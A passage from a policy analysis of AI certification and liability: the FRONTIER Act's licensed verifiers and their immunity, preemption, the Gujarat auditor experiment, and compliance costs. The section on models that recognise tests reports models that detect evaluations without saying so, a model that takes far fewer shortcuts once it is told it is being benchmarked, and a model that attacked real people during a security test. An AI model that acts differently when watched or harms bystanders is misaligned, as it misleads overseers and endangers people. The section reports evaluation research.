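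2. *Access.* The developer gives the IVO its unredacted records and lets it examine systems and talk to staff. It may impose security rules to protect trade secrets.
3. *Report.* At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report lists any weaknesses and the corrections the IVO recommends.
4. *Reply.* The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
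5. *Publication.* Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
6. *Escalation.* If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a further report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

A developer that refuses access or fails to reply could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for declining to make a correction that the IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's regulations might add one. A developer that declined would, however, have a signed opinion on file with the government that its safeguards were inadequate.

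The process would take time to start. If Congress had passed the bill on January 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have had until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers get a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed before they must hire one. Even if that IVO received its licence on the day the rules came out, the duty would begin in mid-2028 and the first report could arrive at the end of that year.

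### What the IVO would certify

The IVO measures a developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

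Taken literally, that test is easy for a popular product to pass. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer could have halved the risk by spending $1 million and didn't. That change would have cut the expected loss by $5 billion a year, and any jury that believed those numbers would call the developer careless for not making it.

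The tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost for this reason. A law that excused every developer with a satisfactory IVO report would therefore excuse some that were plainly careless. The FRONTIER Act does not give developers this blanket protection. A developer could show a jury the report as evidence of care, and the injured person could point to a cheap precaution that the report did not require.

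The reports could also help victims, just as an audit of the refund agent could help the retailer. They would be easier to obtain, because developers would have to publish redacted versions, and both the developer and the IVO would have to keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years.

The bill might also affect state lawsuits. Developers could argue that the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for safety frameworks are mandatory federal standards that trigger the Texas presumption. The argument looks weak, since those requirements govern a company's procedures and would seldom address the risk that caused an injury. Kia made a similar argument and lost because its crash tests did not measure the fault at issue.

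### Periodic audits and approval before release

The FRONTIER Act does not require a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. The developer publishes its report on the model before or at release, and it can defer publication for some confidential releases if it sends the report to the Under Secretary. If a very large developer received a satisfactory IVO report in January and released a far more capable model in February, its next regular IVO report might not be due until July.

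The IVO's continuous engagement narrows that gap. It covers models the developer uses only internally, so the IVO may know about the February model long before customers do. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after a significant change. But the model is on sale while the IVO works.

The government's strongest power would be an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk:

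- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it, and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
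- In general, a developer cannot challenge the order in court until it is final. The federal district court in Washington would then hear the case.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under a system of emergency orders, a developer can release its model unless the government shows a reason to stop it. Under approval before release, the developer must show that the model is safe enough before selling it. The difference matters most when evidence is thin, as it often is for a new model, because only the approval system would then keep the model off the market.

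After the first year, large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. This would be the only real condition on entry, and it amounts to registration. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official judges the model before accepting the statement.

California's original SB 813 was closer to approval of each model, since an MRO certified a particular model or application and decided which updates needed a new certificate, but certification was voluntary. Illinois's yearly audits are compulsory but assess the developer. None of these laws and bills combines the two features a full certification system would need, a compulsory check and a decision on each model before release.

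### Immunity for the verifier

The FRONTIER Act's advance indemnity would go to the IVO. If a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed materialised, the IVO would be immune from all claims over the resulting losses under federal and state law, provided it was licensed at the time of the assessment.

The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk very likely to outweigh any benefit. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil suits, and cannot demand the IVO's documents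 until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request. An IVO that acted in line with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

Suppose a model helps hackers shut down a group of hospitals. Sixty patients die, and the attack causes $2 billion in property damage. The developer's IVO had missed the weakness in the model.

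| Who is claiming | From the developer | From an IVO that was careless | From an IVO guilty of wilful misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | Yes, under ordinary state law | No | Yes |
| Owners of the damaged property | Yes, under ordinary state law | No | No |

The last cell follows from the wording of the exception, which covers death and serious physical injury only. An IVO that knowingly signed a false report could face a civil suit from the families, and owners who had lost $2 billion could recover nothing from it. (The bill separately forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations, and the Under Secretary could revoke its licence.)

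The immunity has a threshold like the one in Illinois's SB 3444. If the attack had killed 40 patients and destroyed $500 million of property, the harm would not have met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The victims could then try to sue the IVO under state law, although courts are often reluctant to hold an auditor liable to people who did not hire it. The yearly auditors of large developers get no immunity unless they also hold an IVO licence.

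There is a practical case for limiting verifiers' liability. An IVO might earn a few million dollars a year from a client whose model could cause many billions in losses. Insurers are unlikely to cover an IVO for that amount when developers cannot get enough cover. Without a limit, the only firms willing to do the work might be those with too few assets to worry about a judgment. But the bill's protection goes much further than a cap on damages would, and it affects how carefully a verifier works.

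A developer that paid the victims could normally ask a court to make a careless auditor pay part of the compensation. Because the IVO would be immune from all claims for loss relating to the catastrophe, the developer, and therefore its shareholders, would probably have to bear the IVO's share as well as pay for the verification.

### Preemption and injury claims

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification of how developers handle that risk, and reporting of safety incidents. The sponsors aimed this at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Federal audits would therefore replace Illinois's, possibly before the first Illinois audit took place. The sponsors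 clearly meant to cover laws that states had already passed, though a state could argue that the word "new" exempts them.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier, broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing AI developers, had concerns about the June draft but praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases.

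The July bill does not mention injury lawsuits, but it preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence and product liability law fit that description. The bill would probably affect different claims as follows.

The sinus surgery patient sues the maker for a dangerous design. Her claim does not involve catastrophic risk, so the bill does not apply to it.

After a catastrophe, the families of the hospital patients sue the developer for carelessly releasing an unsafe model. Their claim rests on ordinary state law and should survive.

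The families could argue that the developer was careless because it hid test results or refused an extra audit. The developer would reply that a verdict against it creates a state requirement in an area that Congress has taken over. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Riegel*, the catheter case. The families have a good answer in the exception for generally applicable laws, which the medical device law does not contain in those words, but they might have to litigate the point for years before a jury heard their case.

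*A state law on AI liability.* Suppose a state made developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. The bill would not override this law, because it overrides only state rules on disclosure, audits and reports, and the law would require none of these. The bill's exception for general laws would not apply, since the law would target AI developers.

The FRONTIER Act would also leave states free to give developers legal protection. A law like Ohio's HB 628 is hard to call an obligation, because it offers a benefit to companies that accept verification and companies can refuse. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, states could no longer require audits for catastrophic risk but could still reward companies for having them. Over time, that could make state law more favourable to developers than it is now.

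One sentence preserving common-law injury claims would remove most of the doubt about lawsuits. Without it, neither investors nor victims can be sure how a court would treat a claim about poor disclosure.

### Anthropic's draft and the state of the federal debate

On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision.

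| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The Under Secretary licenses the IVOs of very large developers | No licence |
| Stopping a model | The Secretary's order takes effect at once, and a court can review it later | The government must persuade a court first |
| State law | Overrides state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to change |

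The licence would make it much easier for lawmakers to justify any later legal protection for developers, since they would otherwise be relying on the opinion of a body that no official had examined. Under the SAFETY Act, the government itself reviews the technology and then limits the seller's liability.

Supporters say the FRONTIER Act would replace differing state rules with a single set and spare small companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers could accept a single set of rules in place of a liability shield, because uniform rules are certain to lower their compliance costs, while a shield helps only if something goes wrong.

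Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. This section describes the immunity and preemption provisions of the July bill, and the new version could change either.

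### Arguments over the bargain

Supporters of trading legal protection for verification first point to how fast AI changes. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that traditional agencies cannot keep up with it, and that independent experts could set strong standards while still answering to the government. On this view, Fathom and other private verifiers can update their tests in weeks, while an agency needs years to change a rule.

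In 2025, Dean Ball, who later joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposed that private bodies under government oversight certify AI developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection is narrower than in the original SB 813, because developers would stay liable for their products' own failures. It also fits a common intuition that a company should not be liable for every crime its customers commit with a general-purpose tool.

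Supporters can add that lawsuits give developers poor guidance. A jury rules on one accident after it happens, and another jury may rule differently. A verifier gives developers a clearer answer in advance about how much testing is enough.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues the opposite, because even the largest developers could be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. He has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer's conduct also created a risk of catastrophe, so that it pays for the larger danger while it still has money. A shield for certified developers would block those smaller cases, the only ones in which a court could collect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has also criticised legal shields for AI developers.

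The two sides disagree less about verification than about what the public should give up in return for it. Ball's proposal needs a reward because developers would join by choice. Illinois made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so neither needs a reward to get developers to take part. Where verification is compulsory, the argument for a shield has to rest on the certainty it gives investors and insurers, which is harder to justify to bereaved families.

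A legal shield could still return if Congress cannot pass a mandate, or if states that lose the power to require audits decide to reward them instead. For now, there is also some pressure to expand liability. In October a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

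## Whether certificates keep their value

If a legislature gives companies legal protection in exchange for certification, the public can lose what it was promised in two ways. A protected company may stop taking precautions that the certificate does not require, and the certifier may pass companies that should fail.

### Care beyond the standard

Suppose a certified AI developer finds a precaution that its standard does not mention. The precaution costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $1 million a year, so society gains a net $0.5 million a year if the developer adopts it. The developer's own gain depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay.

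| Developer's legal position | Expected saving on claims | Saving minus cost | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully liable | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Presumption that defeats 60% of claims | $0.4 million | –$0.1 million | No |
| Immune | $0 | –$0.5 million | No |

In this case partial protection has the same result as immunity. If the precaution cost $0.3 million, the developer with the presumption would take it, but the immune developer still would not. Unlike immunity, a presumption therefore discourages only the more expensive precautions.

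Under a liability cap, by contrast, the precaution saves the developer 1% of the most it could have to pay, so it is worthwhile if the cap is above $50 million. A $60 million cap would give investors a known maximum without changing this decision, though victims would bear the other $40 million of the loss if it happened. A company's assets also limit what it can pay, so a developer with less than $50 million would skip the precaution even if it were fully liable.

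Under a law passed in spring 2026, Connecticut is trying certificates that would help a company in court without shielding it completely. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs to issue them in a pilot lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The effect on how careful companies are will depend on how many claims the certificates defeat, and the pilot is too new to show that.

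A certifier can also add the precaution to its standard, so that every certified company has to pay for it. Until the certifier does so, each company that declines the precaution leaves society $0.5 million a year worse off. If 20 companies are in this position and the certifier revises its standard every two years, the delay could cost society $20 million. The FRONTIER Act is meant to shorten such delays by leaving the test methods out of the statute. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep pace with new models, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete.

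But a certifier can add only the precautions it knows about, and the developer will often learn of them first. Lawmakers could require certified companies to report new risks, though this can discourage an immune company from looking for them. Suppose looking for the precaution costs $100,000 and has an even chance of success, and a company that reports the risk must adopt the precaution. A fully liable company gains $150,000 on average by looking. An immune company loses $350,000 on average, so it does better not to look.

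A reporting duty therefore works best if somebody outside the company is also looking for faults. The FRONTIER Act gives part of that job to the IVO. Independent researchers could do more of it, but developers often discourage them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outsiders who test its systems. The paper calls for a safe harbor for people doing good-faith research. SB 813's original defence, by contrast, would have protected the companies responsible for the faults.

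### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on lenient certifiers comes from a two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certification.

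But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

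- *Assignment.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- *Payment.* A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- *Checks.* Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Bonuses.* In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

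The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. The colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking unusually clean:

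| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that the plant complied. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

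The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a fall of 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on anti-poverty policies. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

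The researchers introduced random assignment, better pay and repeat readings together, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Honest reports affected plants only because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

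Even so, the Gujarat experiment is strong evidence against relying on the usual safeguards alone. The state already had certified auditors, auditor rotation and a penalty for false reports, yet almost a third of readings were falsely reported as clean. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, which shows that a government can make this change to a working audit system.

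### Credit ratings and breast implants

Similar conflicts appear in richer countries with more experienced auditors. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a rating agency where one team handled new business and another monitored old ratings, both judging bundles of loans sold to investors. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Other research compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the issuer and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

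A certifier can also fail because it doesn't examine the right evidence. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which French inspectors discovered in 2010. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never checked PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. A patient who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

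In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European law did not generally require a certifier to make surprise visits or test the implants, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. The court left damages to national law. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have done everything the rules required without finding out what was in the implants. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same weakness, because it does not test the AI itself.

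### Who chooses the AI assessor

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire a licensed IVO "of its choice", according to an essay supporting the bill by Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill requires an IVO to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A large developer's yearly auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. But a developer could obey all these rules and still replace a strict verifier with a more agreeable one. The essay *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes the same objection to New York's law, arguing that conflict-of-interest rules do not remove the bias when developers choose their own assessors.

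King expects competition to keep verifiers honest, because developers will avoid an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also dislike a strict one. In Gujarat, competition for customers pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. King's better argument is that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that does poor work.

Developers have even more freedom when the assessment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. An audit firm could agree to test only a few safeguards, or assess controls it had helped to design, and still satisfy the commitment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits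 and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, says developers may decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply. That makes sense for a company that wants useful advice, but it is a poor basis for a certificate because the company being examined decides what the examiner sees.

Many AI assessors are also small enough that losing one big client would hurt them badly, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a body that would accredit assessors and fund their work, similar to the central fund in Gujarat. AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by judging it badly. This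 would improve the assessor's incentives, but insurers would first have to offer large developers far more cover than they do now.

Some parts of the Gujarat system would be easy to copy. A levy on a handful of very large developers could pay for every assessment. Random assignment would be harder, because an IVO needs time to learn a developer's systems and the government may license only a few. Assigning an IVO for three years at a time would reduce the time spent learning new systems and still take the choice away from the developer. The FRONTIER Act already includes a version of the repeat readings. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, though the bill does not specify how often.

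Even an independent assessor achieves little if the law requires it to assess the wrong thing. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

### Can the loss of a licence replace a lawsuit?

The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe, so it relies mostly on their fear of losing their licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence or departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously weakened its work. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This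 exception rewards IVOs for being strict about finding and reporting problems.

Whether the threat works depends on how likely the government is to notice a lenient report. For example, an IVO might have two clients, each worth $2 million a year in profit, which makes its licence worth $40 million over ten years. If it honestly writes a harsh report on one client, there is a 20% chance that the client will leave, taking $20 million of future profit, so the report costs the IVO $4 million on average. The table shows what a lenient report would cost it.

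| How the leniency could come to light | Chance | What the IVO would lose | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster, and the IVO is immune | 1% | Its licence | $0.4 million |
| A disaster, and the IVO is liable but has only $10 million | 1% | Its licence and its assets | $0.5 million |
| The government repeats one assessment in five | 20% | Its licence | $8 million |

Liability hardly changes such a small firm's decision, because disasters are rare and it could not pay much anyway, but regular checks change the decision completely. The example assumes that a repeat assessment always catches leniency, but the result would hold if it caught a little over half of cases. Revocation can therefore give a small verifier more reason to be strict than lawsuits would, as long as the government looks for bad work before anyone gets hurt.

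The bill does not guarantee this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the work the bill would give the Under Secretary, including writing the licensing rules, setting minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and reviewing the thresholds. The bill's definition of the post covers little more than its appointment by the Secretary of Commerce. With that much to do and no staff provided for in the bill, the office might repeat very few assessments. It might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three IVOs, because an IVO's clients are legally required to have one.

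Revocation also does not compensate victims. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in a statement calling for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would make an IVO accountable to the Under Secretary for those outcomes, but its immunity clause would prevent most victims from holding a careless IVO to account, which does not fit Fathom's statement.

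### The case for protecting verifiers

Supporters of immunity argue that few firms could afford to enter the market without it. Suppose an IVO charges $5 million a year to assess a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a court would order it to pay $500 million if it missed the danger. Its expected liability would be $5 million a year, equal to its fee. If an insurer covered the risk, held $495 million in capital and needed a 10% return on it, the premium would be about $55 million a year before expenses.

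Very large developers could probably pay even $55 million. The FRONTIER Act puts a company in this tier only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so $55 million would be less than 2% of its average yearly spending. The bigger obstacle is that there may be no insurer willing to sell so much cover. Without it, some IVOs might assess only the safest developers, and the others would struggle to find the verifier the law required them to hire.

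This is a good argument for limiting an IVO's liability, but a weaker one for removing nearly all of it. If the law capped liability at $50 million, the most that AIUC or Munich Re reportedly offers one AI customer, the premium in the example would be about $5.5 million before expenses, which the IVO could add to its fee. Victims of a $2 billion disaster would not recover much more, but the IVO's insurer would have up to $50 million at stake and therefore a reason to check the IVO's work, which otherwise only the Under Secretary would do.

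The bill would also produce evidence on the question by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept others out of the market and what threatened their independence. Congress could start with a cap and raise the protection if too few firms applied. Removing immunity would be harder once verifiers had built their businesses around it.

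### Models that recognise tests

Even a strict and independent certifier needs tests that predict how an AI system will behave in use. Such tests are getting harder to design because the newest models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Reading what a model writes is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether it has noticed the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model has also behaved as if it knew it was being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

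Recognising a test matters because some models then behave differently. In November 2026 a researcher who writes as peralice gave two Claude models a task that offered an easy way to cheat, then repeated it with one added line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

| Model | Runs with a shortcut | Runs with a shortcut after the added line |
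|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a certifier allowed shortcuts in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass whenever it knew about the test and fail badly when it did not. The researcher calls the results very tentative, and they come from one added line in a single task. But they agree with what Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Reducing a model's awareness of the test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness decreased it.

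In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need to know both to judge how much weight to give a good result.

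The hypothetical refund agent's 5,000 passed scenarios show an insurer that it rarely fails, but only if it behaves the same way with shoppers as with testers. If it doesn't, running another 5,000 scenarios of the same kind would make the estimated failure rate more precise but no more accurate.

During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. A certifier can therefore refuse a certificate on the basis of a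 test with more confidence than it can grant one.

Better access for evaluators would help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testing only a model's answers is no longer enough to detect deception, and that evaluators need to examine its internal workings. Apollo would benefit from such access as an evaluator, but the results from Anthropic's models support its argument. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could ask for access to a developer's systems, while an auditor hired voluntarily gets only the access its client agrees to.

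Certifiers can also study records of real use, such as the logs of an agent's actions that AIUC's standard requires. These records show how the system treated actual customers, so they avoid most of the problem. But they exist only after release, which makes them more useful for renewing a certificate than for deciding whether a new model should go on sale.

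## Certification costs and competition

A certificate that costs every company the same amount takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. An AI certificate costing $2 million a year, for example, would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% from one with $10 million. If both would otherwise earn a 15% profit margin, the large company's profit would fall from $150 million to $148 million, while the small one would go from a $1.5 million profit to a $500,000 loss.

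The large company may even end up with higher profits. If ten such small competitors close and it picks up half of their $100 million in sales at the same margin, it earns an extra $7.5 million, against a cost of $2 million.

How much a company's size helps depends on what the certificate covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, so a large company can spread the cost of one audit over everything it sells, but an AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent. If the $2 million certificate covered only one product, a company with $1 billion in sales spread evenly over 50 products would pay $100 million to certify them all. That is 10% of its revenue, half the share the startup would pay.

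### What compliance costs now

Most published estimates of certification costs are far below $2 million a year. The most detailed comes from the Department of Defense (2024), which has begun to require security certificates from companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information. The department estimated that a certificate would cost a small contractor $104,670 over three years.

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that build AI products, including Mistral and Helsing, about the standards for the EU's AI Act. According to a summary of the study, *Making digital regulation work*, costs start at about €200,000 a year for small companies. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a total of €300,000 from the same study, more than €200,000 of it for certification. Kilian runs an AI testing company,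 which could gain from required tests, but he also sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to pay for them.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports California's official cost estimates for two sets of privacy rules. One requires companies to assess the risks of how they use personal data, and the other covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates the cost of a broader bill, AB 1018.

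| Requirement | Estimated cost per company | Yearly share of 10 million in sales |
|---|---|---|
| US defence security certificate | $104,670 over three years | 0.35% |
| EU AI Act standards | €200,000 to €300,000 a year | 2% to 3% |
| California risk assessment | $6,768 in the first year | 0.07% |
| California rules on automated decisions | $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| California's AB 1018 | $2 million to $6 million over ten years | 2% to 6% |

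A company with $10 million in sales could probably bear any of these costs. A company with €1 million in sales would spend 20% to 30% of its revenue on the EU standards. The problem in the $2 million example is therefore real, but it affects smaller companies than the example suggests.

The AB 1018 figures are the least reliable, because Rinehart got them by asking language models how long the paperwork would take. Rinehart's sounder point is that the official estimates assume a company's own staff do the work, when many small companies would have to hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour, the 120 hours in California's estimate for a risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768.

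People often quote 17% as the extra cost that regulation adds to an AI system. According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), that is the top of the range in one 2021 estimate for the EU's AI Act. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives 17% as an approximate overhead, without saying that it is an upper estimate. The article adds a fair warning that such percentages treat compliance as a cost that grows with company size, and so understate the burden on small companies.

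Forecasts for the whole economy are even less useful. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030, and the Chamber's own estimate that applying the law nationwide could mean 92,000 fewer. Colorado has about 2% of American jobs, so the state projection scales up to roughly two million nationwide, about 20 times the Chamber's estimate, though the Chamber may have measured a narrower effect.

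### Other advantages of size

Large companies can also influence what the certificate requires. Kilian and colleagues found that participation and influence in the European standards committees were uneven. Committee work can take an engineer years, and a startup with ten employees cannot spare one for that long. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports concern that the standards may favour large companies over small ones and citizens. The committee can also adopt international standards directly, and small European companies have even less say in those. One organisation questioned the European Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts, and later complained to the European Ombudsman.

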